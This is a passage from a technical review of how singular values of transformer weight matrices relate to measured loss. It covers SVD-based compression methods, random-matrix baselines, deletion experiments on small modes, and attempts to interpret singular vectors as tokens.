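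Even so, the method fixed the failure that appeared when BERT's singular values were deleted one tenth at a time. With plain SVD, the drop in performance shrank steadily from 25.4% for the largest tenth to 0.1% for the ninth, then jumped to 4.9% for the smallest. Plain SVD therefore ranked the first nine groups correctly but misranked the last, which compression removes first. Based on average σ² alone, deleting the smallest tenth should have done about half as much damage as deleting the ninth, but it did 49 times as much. After Fisher weighting, deleting the smallest tenth reduced performance by only 0.2%. In an appendix that repeats the test on eight language tasks, deleting the smallest tenth usually caused a significant drop with plain SVD but never did with Fisher weighting.

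Since Fisher weighting changes only how much each input counts, BERT's smallest modes probably respond to inputs that are unusually strong or that the loss is unusually sensitive to, though the experiments don't measure this directly. In another test, on the sentence-similarity task, plain SVD scored clearly worse when it kept 30% of the modes than when it kept 20%, so adding the modes with the next-largest singular values can lower the score.

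*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) uses activations but not gradients. It mainly addresses outliers, which are input numbers much larger than the rest, because a small error in the weights that multiply them causes a large error in the output. The method runs a small amount of text through the model, averages the absolute value of each input number, raises each average to a power α (0.5 in the experiments), and puts the results on the diagonal of S. Weights that multiply large inputs therefore count for more in the SVD.

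This correction can be too weak to put the modes in the right order. If the inputs in the example always have sizes 0.032 and 2, then α = 0.5 gives S = diag(0.18, 1.41) and WS = diag(1.78, 1.41), so the method still keeps mode 1 and makes the larger output error. With α = 1, WS is diag(0.32, 2) and the order is right. Even with α = 1, a diagonal S ignores correlations between input coordinates.

*SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the diagonal matrix with one that accounts for these correlations. It factors C as SSᵀ by Cholesky decomposition, with S triangular. Multiplying the inputs by S⁻¹ whitens them, making them uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. For any replacement matrix W′, the average squared output error is the trace of (W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ. Substituting SSᵀ for C turns this into the squared Frobenius norm of WS − W′S. By the Eckart-Young theorem,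 cutting the SVD of WS after k modes therefore gives the smallest output error that any rank-k matrix can achieve. The squared error is the sum of the discarded squared singular values.

In the example, WS is diag(0.32, 2), and its squared singular values are the output errors 0.1 and 4. Whitening has a larger effect when inputs are correlated. Let W = diag(2, 1), and let the two inputs each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.9. Deleting W's second mode gives an average squared output error of 1. The squared singular values of WS are 4.84 and 0.16, so the best rank-one replacement has an error of only 0.16. The error is smaller because one input largely predicts the other, so a single direction can capture most of the variation in both.

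The singular values of WS therefore belong to new modes that mix W's own. This is fine for compression, but the importance of W's own modes is given by σᵢ²·vᵢᵀCvᵢ, not by the whitened spectrum.

### Compression at matched sizes

Wang and colleagues compared all of these methods on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity is better, and the uncompressed model scores 5.68. The last column gives results for whitening without the weight update that their full method adds at high compression.

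| Parameters removed | Plain SVD | Fisher weighting | Activation scaling | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,061 | 1,727 | 11.14 | 7.94 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 18,156 | 1,407 | 13.73 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 32,194 | 57,057 | 66.62 |

Storing k modes of an n-by-n matrix takes 2kn numbers, so removing 20% of the parameters means keeping only 40% of the modes. Plain SVD has to delete more than half of the modes before it saves any space. The table shows that plain SVD fails badly when it deletes most of a matrix's modes, but it doesn't show what happens when plain SVD deletes only a few. Differences between models that have already collapsed also mean little, since plain SVD scored 13,103 with 30% of the parameters removed, which is better than its score with 20% removed.

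In the LLaMA family, plain SVD does less damage to larger models. With 20% of the parameters removed, perplexity with plain SVD was 946 at 13 billion parameters, 54 at 30 billion and 11.27 at 65 billion, where whitening gave 6.58. But plain SVD can still do badly on a large model. *Swift-SVD* (2026) omits plain SVD's perplexity on Qwen-32B because the values were too large to be informative.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how many modes each matrix keeps. With 5% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed, Yuan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,800 for plain SVD at a uniform rank, and 136 when they chose each matrix's rank by testing its effect on perplexity. Activation scaling with the same kind of search gave a perplexity of 5.78. On LLaMA-2-7B with 20% removed, adding the search to whitening lowered the perplexity from 8.38 to 6.86, but with 40% removed it raised the perplexity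 from 16.14 to 19.12.

More recent methods choose the ranks without testing each matrix separately. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) sets each matrix's compression from its theoretical truncation error. *Dobi-SVD* learns the cut-off points by gradient descent and reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA-7B with 40% removed. That figure is not directly comparable with those in the table because it comes from a different experiment.

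Whitening improves task accuracy less than it improves perplexity. With 60% removed, the full whitening method averaged 0.31 on seven reasoning tests, compared with 0.30 for plain SVD and 0.52 for the original model. A ranking that preserves next-word prediction fairly well can still lose most of the ability these tests measure.

### Singular values against measured loss

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of singular values with measured loss. The unembedding is the last matrix of a language model. It turns the final activation vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because only the softmax follows the unembedding, we can write the curvature exactly as H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where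 p is the vector of predicted probabilities. For a change δy in the logits, ½δyᵀHδy is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

A change in the logits therefore matters only if it shifts the logits of likely tokens relative to each other. Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of about one half each. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and increases the expected loss by about ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens moves the logits just as far but barely affects the loss. The singular values of the unembedding don't reflect this difference because they weight every token equally.

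Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, after folding the normalisation gains into the unembedding. He sorted the singular directions into twenty equal bands, replaced the activation's component in one band with its average, and compared the effect with changes of the same length in random directions. Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did, but in every model they changed both the predicted probabilities and the loss, on average, several times as much as random changes did. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

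The difference between the two most likely tokens explains this. The bottom band contains 5% of the directions but several times that share of the difference. Across the twenty bands, a band's share of the difference correlated with its effect on the prediction at 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

He then truncated the unembedding by 5%, 10% and 20% of its rank. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random directions, in all ten models at all three levels. Removing those with the smallest expected effect on the prediction raised the loss less than random removal did in every model at 10% and 20%, and in most models at 5%. Whitening did even better in most models, although it takes no account of which tokens are likely. But whitening can use any subspace, while the other two rankings were limited to the unembedding's own singular directions,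 so this result doesn't show that the loss factor is unimportant.

The plain ranking may well work especially badly for the unembedding, since only a few of its many thousands of outputs matter at any moment. Xu did not test matrices inside the network. Practical experience with compression also suggests that the ranking works badly for the unembedding. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, left the unembedding uncompressed in their models because even moderate truncation of the embedding and unembedding matrices sharply reduced quality.

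### What the corrections cost

Every correction measures importance relative to a sample of text. If the sample contains no French, directions used only for French text have almost no strength in C, and deleting them seems to do little harm. Wang and colleagues measured a mild version of this effect on LLaMA-7B with 20% of its parameters removed. When they took the sample from C4, a collection of web pages, instead of WikiText-2, perplexity rose from 7.94 to 8.62 on WikiText-2 and fell from 15.84 to 13.77 on C4. The choice of text also affects comparisons between methods. With both methods calibrated on WikiText-2, whitening gave a much lower perplexity than activation scaling on that dataset (7.94 versus 11.14), but the two were nearly equal on C4 (15.84 versus 15.93).

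Compressing the earlier layers also changes C for the later ones, because they receive different inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore added a step that refits each compressed matrix to its new inputs. This helped when they removed 40% or more of the parameters. At 20%, it made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 7.94 to 8.25, so fitting each layer more closely to its new inputs did not always improve the whole model.

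The formulas for the loss hold only for small changes, and deleting a mode with a large singular value is a large one. Suppose σ = 3, the slope of the loss with respect to σ is 0.02, and the curvature is 0.1. The first-order estimate is −0.06, a slight improvement. The curvature term adds ½ × 0.1 × 9 = 0.45, so the deletion raises the loss by 0.39. Second-order formulas also fail when the curvature changes between σ and zero. The formulas are most reliable for ranking modes that barely affect the loss. For comparing large modes, it is safer to delete them and measure the loss.

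The methods also differ in how much memory and time they need. Activation scaling and whitening need only forward passes, but Fisher weighting needs gradients, which take more memory. Wang and colleagues ran out of memory on a single A100 graphics processor when they tried Fisher weighting on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. For the 7-billion-parameter model, whitening took 15 minutes, including the refitting step, whereas activation scaling took 5.5 hours, nearly all of it spent searching for ranks.

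### When the plain ranking is good enough

If the input strengths vᵢᵀCvᵢ of all modes lie within a factor of 25 of each other, the output-error formula implies that the plain ranking can misorder two modes only when their singular values are within a factor of 5. The plain ranking is therefore more reliable under uneven inputs when the singular values fall steeply. In the BERT test, the average singular value fell from 2.67 in the largest tenth to 0.35 in the smallest, a factor of 57 when squared. A 57-fold difference in input strength and sensitivity combined would be enough to cancel that whole range.

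Ranking directions by singular value alone is also more reliable for broad comparisons than for choosing which of the lowest-ranked directions to delete. It ordered the first nine groups in BERT correctly. At the unembedding, the effect on the prediction per unit of logit change stayed within about a factor of two of the random baseline over most of the spectrum, and Xu concludes that the singular value remains a reasonable guide there.

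Training can bring the ranking by singular value closer to the ranking by effect on the loss. Suppose training minimises the loss plus λ times the sum of the singular values. At a minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to every nonzero singular value must be −λ, to balance the penalty. To first order, deleting a mode with singular value σ then raises the loss by λσ, so the modes rank by singular value. The curvature term can still change this order, and practical optimisers only approximate such a minimum.

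Andriianov and colleagues trained language models with a penalty of this kind. They calculated each matrix's effective rank from its plain singular values. Cutting each matrix down to that rank preserved the model's quality, and cutting further degraded it sharply, so the plain singular values roughly predicted how far a matrix could be cut. Whitening still gave the lowest loss in their matched comparison of compression methods.

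For an ordinary model, you can check the ranking with one pass over a sample of text by recording C for the matrix, calculating σᵢ²·vᵢᵀCvᵢ for each mode, and comparing the resulting order with the order of the singular values. If the orders differ, the singular values don't correctly rank the modes' contributions to the outputs on that text. Even if they match, the sensitivity of the loss could still change the order, which you can test by deleting a few modes from different parts of the spectrum.

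## Removing parts of the spectrum and measuring the damage

The most direct way to learn whether a mode matters to the loss is to delete it and measure the loss again. Interpreting the result requires a baseline, because weight matrices usually start out random, and a random matrix already has large and small singular values. In a random 768-by-768 matrix, for example, the top tenth of the modes holds about 31% of the squared norm and the bottom tenth holds less than 0.1%. Researchers disagree about the smallest modes in trained models. Some report that deleting them does serious damage, and others that it can make a model more accurate.

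### What a random matrix looks like

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the distribution of singular values for a large matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let m be the length of the matrix's shorter side and n the length of its longer side, and write σ̃ for s√n. The singular values then fall between two edges:

ν± = σ̃(1 ± √(m/n))

The MLP matrices in BERT are 768 by 3,072, so m/n is 1/4 and the edges are 0.5σ̃ and 1.5σ̃. With s = 0.02, σ̃ is 1.11 and the edges are 0.55 and 1.66. For a square matrix, m/n is 1 and the edges are 0 and 2σ̃.

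The lower edge depends on the shape because of how much room the rows have. In 3,072 dimensions, the other 767 rows can reproduce only about a quarter of any one row's squared length, so no mixture of the rows comes close to cancelling out. In 768 dimensions, the other 767 rows can reproduce nearly all of it. Some mixtures then almost cancel, and these give singular values near zero. Between the edges, the density of singular values is

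P(ν) = (n/m) · √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ̃²ν)

For a square matrix, this curve is a quarter circle, highest at zero. A random 768-by-768 matrix has about five singular values below 0.01σ̃, so a value that small in a trained square matrix is not evidence of learning. In a 768-by-3,072 matrix, the same value would be far below the lower edge, where a random matrix almost never has singular values. Only rectangular matrices can therefore have outliers below the edge.

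### What a threshold can and cannot separate

Some compression methods use the upper edge as a cut-off. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) treat a trained matrix as the sum of a signal matrix and a noise matrix with independent random entries. Their method keeps singular values above the edge as signal and deletes the rest as noise. The Eckart-Young theorem can't justify this step. As Nadakuditi (2013) points out in *When Are the Most Informative Components for Inference Also the Principal Components?*, the theorem concerns the best way to represent a noisy matrix, not how to infer the signal inside it.

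Random matrix theory describes how well the threshold recovers the signal when the model holds. A signal mode of strength θ produces an outlier only if θ is greater than σ̃(m/n)^¼, which is 0.71σ̃ for a 768-by-3,072 matrix. The noise also inflates the outlier's singular value and rotates its singular vectors away from the true ones. We can calculate the following values for that shape, with σ̃ = 1, from the formulas that Nishikawa and colleagues use. The last column gives the squared cosine between the true and observed singular vectors on the matrix's shorter side, where 1 means perfect recovery.

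| Strength of the signal mode | Observed singular value | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No outlier | Near 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 0.98 |

A learned mode of strength 0.6 does not show up in the spectrum. Its direction is spread thinly over many modes inside the edges predicted by the Marchenko-Pastur law, so deleting those modes deletes it too. A matrix may therefore contain learned structure even when its spectrum fits that law. A mode just above the upper edge, with a singular value of 1.58, is a mixture of signal and noise.

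Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the noise level, and so the threshold for removing singular values, from a trained spectrum. They scored each threshold by the average squared cosine between the singular vectors it keeps and those of the signal. They estimated this average from the theory, giving larger singular values more weight. The two methods scored almost identically, even in the first layer of a small MLP, where they kept 226 and 260 of 1,024 modes. In one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, both kept 10 of 4,096 modes. In the classifier LeNet, cutting every layer at either threshold gave a test accuracy of 76.3%.

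When Nishikawa and colleagues varied the number of modes kept in a layer, the score's correlation with test accuracy averaged between 0.85 and 0.93. Some of this agreement is expected, since both quantities depend on how many modes remain. They tested only small image classifiers, choosing three for which earlier work had rejected a heavy-tailed spectrum, in which the large singular values trail off slowly instead of stopping near an edge. They note that larger networks often have heavy tails, so their results don't establish that the threshold works for a language model.

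A poor estimate of the noise level can also cause errors. The simplest estimate is the standard deviation of the trained matrix's entries, but learned modes raise it. If a 768-by-3,072 noise matrix with σ̃ = 1 acquires ten learned modes of strength 4, its squared norm grows from 768 to about 928. This raises the estimate of σ̃ to 1.10 and the lower edge from 0.50 to 0.55. About 19 random modes then fall below the fitted edge and look like outliers. Fitting the law to the middle of the spectrum avoids most of this error.

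A network can also depend on a matrix that was never trained. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained two versions of a small image classifier, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They deleted modes that made up 80% of the sum of the singular values in those two layers. The fully trained network's accuracy dropped only from 53.5% to 50%, whereas the accuracy of the network with frozen layers fell from 46% to the level of random guessing. Staats and colleagues conclude that the layers after a random matrix can depend on small details of the signal it passes on. The Marchenko-Pastur law can therefore help show where learning has occurred, but it can't show which modes are safe to delete.

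### Both ends of the spectrum in trained transformers

Staats and colleagues applied the random baseline to three language models: BERT, the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices departed further from the Marchenko-Pastur law than the attention-output matrices did. In Pythia, the value matrices developed strong outliers late in training, more of them in block 20 than in block 2, while the attention-output matrices stayed closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Staats and colleagues take these departures as evidence of where the models learned most. However, large singular values can move between the value and output matrices without changing what the attention head computes, which makes the comparison between those two matrices less clear.

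They also found outliers below the lower edge, and the locations of these outliers fit the argument about shape. In Pythia, the outliers appeared in the MLP's up- and down-projections, which are rectangular. In Llama, they appeared in the gate and up-projection matrices and in the key and value matrices, which are not square in that model.

*Small Singular Values Matter* tested whether these outliers were related to the data by comparing each input direction v of a weight matrix with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently. The score for v is its largest cosine with any eigenvector. Two unrelated sets of directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the scores exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and were much lower in between. The final version of the paper,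 published at NeurIPS 2025, reports considerable overlap between the two sets of directions wherever the spectrum departs from the random prediction.

In block 10 of Pythia, the directions with large singular values had begun to line up with the activations after only 1,000 training updates. But in the down-projection, the directions with the smallest singular values did so only in the later stages of pretraining.

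A high score does not prove that a mode is useful, because the score doesn't measure how much the inputs vary along the matching eigenvector. Weight decay could produce high scores at the bottom of the spectrum from directions the model never uses. If the inputs have no component along a direction, the gradient along it is zero, so weight decay shrinks the weights there unopposed. The matrix ends up with a small singular value whose input direction matches a low-variance eigenvector, and deleting that mode would do no harm. The quantity σ²·vᵀCv from the previous section would distinguish these unused modes from useful ones, since it includes the strength of the inputs.

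Deletion experiments provide better evidence. Staats and colleagues sorted the modes of every Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by singular value. They deleted one group at a time from all the matrices of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured the increase in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Deleting the top tenth caused a large increase for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting groups with smaller singular values did steadily less damage, as the common reading predicts. But in the up- and down-projections, deleting the bottom tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

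This last comparison is convincing because the amount of weight removed cannot explain it. The bottom tenth contains less squared norm than any group above it, so if all directions mattered equally, deleting it should do the least damage. Comparisons between matrix types are harder to interpret. In a random square matrix, the bottom tenth holds about 0.08% of the squared norm, but in a random matrix with sides in the ratio 1 to 4 it holds about 3.3%, about 40 times as much. This may be part of the reason the bottom tenth matters more in Pythia's MLP than in its square query matrices.

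### How a small singular value can carry more than a larger one

The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how directions with small singular values can carry more information than directions with larger ones. The earlier draft explains this less formally, arguing that no singular value of a rectangular matrix starts near zero, so training can reduce the weight of one direction relative to the others by shrinking its singular value.

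To see how this could make a small mode important, suppose that σ̃ = 1 and that a typical mode of a rectangular matrix has a singular value of 1 and an average squared input of 1. Deleting it causes an average squared change of 1 in the output. Now suppose that another input direction is very strong, with an average square of 1,000, but the layer needs only a little of it, so training shrinks its singular value to 0.1, far below the lower edge of 0.5. Deleting this mode causes an average squared change of 0.1² × 1,000 = 10, ten times as much as deleting the typical mode.

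Deletion may not be the right test for such a mode. Training has already reduced its singular value from about 1 to 0.1, so deleting the mode removes only the remaining 0.1. Setting the singular value back to 1 would change the output by 0.9² × 1,000 = 810. For singular values below the edge, it therefore makes sense to also raise them to a typical value for a random matrix and measure the loss again. If the loss rises sharply, the model depends on these directions being weak, even if deleting them barely changes the loss.

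### When deleting small modes improves a model

The best-known opposing evidence comes from LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023. LASER deletes the small modes from selected weight matrices of a trained language model, without further training. Sharma and colleagues could often remove well over 90% of a matrix's modes before performance suffered, and some of these deletions greatly improved accuracy.

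LASER's gains come from a search. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) describes LASER as testing cuts matrix by matrix, running the model on the full dataset for each trial. In a model with 30 blocks of six matrices each, testing ten levels of truncation per matrix would mean 1,800 possible cuts. Even if 95% of them made the model worse, 90 would improve it, and the search would select the best one. LASER's results therefore show that some small modes interfere with some tasks, but small modes could still be useful on average.

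A search this wide can also find gains that are due to chance. If a cut changes 20 answers out of 500, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the measured accuracy typically changes by about 0.9 percentage points. The best of 1,800 such cuts, if they were independent, would appear to raise accuracy by about 3 points. An accuracy gain found by searching therefore needs to be checked on questions not used in the search.

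Sreeram and colleagues replace most of the search with a calculation. They report that only a few matrices need checking, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix's singular values identifies which matrices are worth cutting. Their method needs only one gradient step on 100 samples. The first-order score of Abbasi and colleagues uses the same principle. Because the gradient comes from samples of one task, a cut chosen this way might well hurt performance on another task.

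A cut can also improve accuracy on a set of questions while making loss, and therefore perplexity, worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.35. After a cut, these probabilities fall to 0.20 and 0.15, and every other answer is less likely than either. The model now gets the question right, although its loss on that question has risen from 1.20 to 1.61.

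### Does the order of fine-tuning explain the disagreement?

Staats and colleagues propose that small singular values matter mainly after a model has been fine-tuned, which would reconcile LASER with the damage that Hsu and colleagues measured on BERT. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT before deleting modes, while Sharma and colleagues tested LASER on models without additional fine-tuning.

To test this, they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the largest tenth reduced accuracy significantly in both cases, and almost to random guessing when done after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five random seeds, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy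 sharply.

The two conditions differ in more than order, because fine-tuning after the cut gives the model a chance to repair the damage. The bottom modes may therefore have been important in the pretrained model but easy to replace. Retraining can repair a lot, as it did when Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their compressed BERT again. Staats and colleagues also could not have measured the damage on BoolQ without any fine-tuning, because a pretrained BERT has no trained output layer for answering yes or no. LASER's deletions were not followed by any training, so neither condition reproduces them.

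Lining up the experiments shows which combinations have been covered:

| Test | Fine-tuned before the cut? | Trained after the cut? | Modes deleted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | No | No | Small modes in selected matrices | Accuracy sometimes rose |
| Hsu and colleagues, BERT | Yes | No | Smallest tenth in all layers | Performance fell |
| Staats and colleagues, BERT | No | Yes | Smallest tenth in nearly all matrices | Little change in accuracy |
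| Staats and colleagues, BERT | Yes | No | Smallest tenth in nearly all matrices | Accuracy fell sharply |
| Staats and colleagues, Pythia | No | No | Smallest tenth in all matrices of one type | In the MLP, more damage than from middle tenths |

The Pythia experiment counts against the proposed explanation. It used a pretrained model with no fine-tuning before or after the cut, which is how Staats and colleagues describe LASER, yet the smallest modes of the up- and down-projections mattered. Small singular values can therefore be important without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still increase their importance, and the second BERT condition is consistent with that. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* makes the more cautious claim in its abstract that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

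LASER differs from the Pythia experiment in two other ways that could account for the opposite results. It picks its matrices by search instead of cutting all matrices of one type, and it judges the cuts by task accuracy instead of perplexity. An experiment could separate the effect of fine-tuning from these differences by making the same cuts in one model before and after fine-tuning, with no training after the cut and the same measure of loss each time.

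Staats and colleagues also suggest that deleting small modes might improve a model by undoing harm from alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as its developers intend but can make it worse at some tasks. This is hard to combine with their main explanation, which implies that small modes are important in fine-tuned models. Alignment is a kind of fine-tuning, so if the models in the LASER experiments were aligned, their small modes should have been important. If the models had no fine-tuning, there was no alignment to undo.

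The length of fine-tuning may also matter. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a personal project on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reports that the smallest singular values are critical early in fine-tuning but less so after longer training. This is weak evidence, but if it holds up, we cannot tell how fine-tuning affects small singular values in general from one measurement at the end of a run.

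A deletion test also doesn't show which modes fine-tuning changed, because a mode could become important without being changed. Fine-tuning might leave a small mode as it was but change a later layer so that it uses the mode's output. Deleting the mode would then hurt performance only after fine-tuning. Finding where the changes are requires comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning.

### Designing a deletion test

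Comparing groups of modes is misleading because deleting large singular values removes more of the matrix than deleting small ones. Deleting the top tenth would do the most damage even if every direction had equally strong inputs and the loss were equally sensitive to every output. The result therefore confirms that deleting large modes has a large effect, but it doesn't show that their directions have a special role in what the network learned.

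A norm-matched control removes this advantage. Instead of deleting the top group, you shrink its singular values by a fraction c, chosen so that the squared change to the matrix is the same as when you delete the bottom group:

c = √(sum of σ² in the bottom group / sum of σ² in the top group)

For a random matrix with sides in the ratio 1 to 4, the top tenth of singular values holds about 19.5% of the squared norm and the bottom tenth 3.3%, so c is about 0.41. For a random square matrix, c is only about 0.05, which shows how unequal the usual comparison is. For a trained matrix with large outliers, c would be even smaller.

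When the changes are small, the slope of the loss affects the result again. If the loss falls slightly as the top singular values shrink, the control will make shrinking them look harmless. You can cancel the slope by running the test twice, once shrinking the singular values by the fraction c and once enlarging them by the same fraction, and averaging the two changes in loss. For the bottom group, this means setting the singular values to zero in one run and doubling them in the other. The average mostly reflects curvature, so the comparison shows how much the loss depends on each group's directions per unit of squared weight.

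Adding random matrices with the same norm as the deleted part also helps, because it shows how much damage an arbitrary change of that size does. If deleting the bottom tenth does no more damage than the random changes, there is no evidence that its directions are special. Xu's comparison with random directions at the unembedding was a similar control.

Deleting modes in groups saves time but can hide differences between them. A tenth of 768 modes is about 77 modes. If deleting one of them raises the loss by 0.1 and deleting each of the other 76 raises it by 0.001, deleting the group raises it by about 0.18, assuming the effects add up, and one mode accounts for more than half of that. A group can also look harmless because deleting some of its modes raises the loss while deleting others lowers it. Deleting every mode separately in the 72 main matrices of a 12-block BERT would take 55,296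 runs. It takes fewer runs to estimate each mode's effect with the formulas from the previous section, then delete only the highest-scoring modes and a random sample of the others one by one.

The rest of the network can distort the result in either direction. If two modes supply the same information and the next layer needs only one copy, deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting both does serious damage. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a mode carries nothing useful, so the deletion is worth repeating with other modes already removed.

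Normalisation can make the measured damage overstate how much information was lost. Suppose the deleted mode supplied 80% of an activation vector's squared length, at right angles to the rest. The normalisation layer scales what remains back up to the standard size, which multiplies every other component by 1/√0.2 ≈ 2.24. Later layers receive unusual values in directions that the deletion did not directly change. Replacing the mode's output with its average over a sample of text, rather than zero, preserves its constant part and often reduces this effect.

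The norm-matched test and plain deletion can rank the same modes differently, and which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Suppose deleting the top tenth of the modes raises the loss by 2.0, and deleting the bottom tenth raises it by 0.2. Shrinking the top tenth just enough to match the norm of the change made by deleting the bottom tenth raises the loss by 0.05. Someone compressing the model should still delete the bottom tenth first, because that raises the loss less than deleting the top tenth. But the bottom tenth deserves a close look from anyone studying what the matrix has learned, because changing it raises the loss four times as much as a change of the same norm to the top tenth.

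## Checking whether singular vectors are meaningful modes

A deletion test measures how much a mode matters without testing whether the mode is a sensible unit to delete. The SVD splits any matrix into perpendicular modes, even a matrix of random numbers, so the split alone is no evidence that the network uses those particular directions. Whether a singular vector represents one concept, does one job, or is an arbitrary mixture of several is a separate question from how high it ranks. Researchers have mostly studied this by reading the vectors as words and by intervening on them in a running model.

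### Reading singular vectors as words

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) translated singular vectors into tokens. An attention head's value-output matrix writes into the token's main vector, which the unembedding eventually converts into token scores. They therefore multiplied each singular vector by the unembedding and listed the highest-scoring tokens. They did the same for the MLP's up- and down-projections, using whichever side of the SVD lies in the main vector's space. They worked mostly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks.

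Many of the lists had an obvious theme. One attention head in block 22 had different vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random Gaussian matrices produced no themes, and query-key matrices produced far fewer than the other trained matrices.

Millidge and Black labelled 960 up-projection vectors by hand, 40 per block. They counted a vector as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Few vectors passed in the earliest blocks, but most did in the later ones. The top vector usually failed because it only separated the most common words from the rarest. The vectors ranked just after it passed most often, and the pass rate then fell as the singular values got smaller.

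Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. It found 70–80% of them interpretable, with no clear trend by rank. They call the mismatch with the hand labels a major inconsistency and note that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. Their results therefore don't settle whether vectors with larger singular values are more readable, and the hand labels suggest that those with the very largest values are less readable.

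Davis Brown, commenting on this work, reported the same thing in vision models. When he took the SVD of convolutional layers, he found the top direction systematically less interpretable than the rest. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, a texture common to many of the classes the model has to tell apart. But a top vector can be coherent. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) matches singular vectors in the last four layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, with short lists of concepts. Its examples include top-ranked vectors for the colour red, for winter and for pairs of people. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often top vectors are coherent.

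A singular vector may matter a great deal even if its word list has no clear theme. For example, a direction that raises or lowers the scores of all common words together could have a large effect on the loss, because common words are often the right prediction. A clear theme also may not mean that the vector matters, since themed lists are fairly easy to produce. Latent semantic analysis, an old search technique, produces them without any network by taking the SVD of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document. Some of the themes in GPT-2's weights may likewise reflect which words occur together in text.

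*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) replaces human judgement with an automatic score, built on a pretrained encoder of word fragments. These are its averages for the 125-million-parameter Pythia, with the scores of random matrices for comparison:

| Directions | Trained model | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Value-output matrix, right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0695 |
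| Value-output matrix, left singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0698 |
| Up-projection, singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0689 |
| Up-projection, single neurons | 0.0864 | 0.0689 |
| Down-projection, singular vectors | 0.0728 | 0.0691 |
| Down-projection, single neurons | 0.0796 | 0.0688 |

In the MLP, singular vectors scored barely above random and below the weights of single neurons, which Millidge and Black had considered the worse unit. One side of the value-output decomposition did much better. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because the same source gives identical trained-model scores for the query-key matrices, to four decimal places, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

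Reading a vector through the unembedding also leaves out everything that later layers do. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured the effect of this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. They added output directions to a layer's output while the model ran, then compared the changes in the final token scores with those predicted from the unembedding. For the MLP, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. For attention outputs, it was between 0 and 0.53 in the first six layers and 0.75 in the last. A themed list from an early layer is therefore a poor guide to what the direction does, which may partly explain why readability rose with depth in GPT-2.

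Millidge and Black's editing experiment is better evidence that the model uses these modes, because it measures how removing them changes the model's output. They subtracted one mode at a time from a head in block 22 and ran a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the head's "fire" mode lowered the probability of that word much more than deleting its other modes did, and deleting the "ice" mode raised it. But the edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which Millidge and Black attribute to similar processing in many other parts of the network.

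### Separate jobs inside one attention head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for modes that particular tasks depend on, instead of starting from what the modes look like. They used GPT-2 Small and three tasks:

- Indirect objects: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".
- Pronouns: "So David is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he".
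- Years: "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" should continue with a number above 14.

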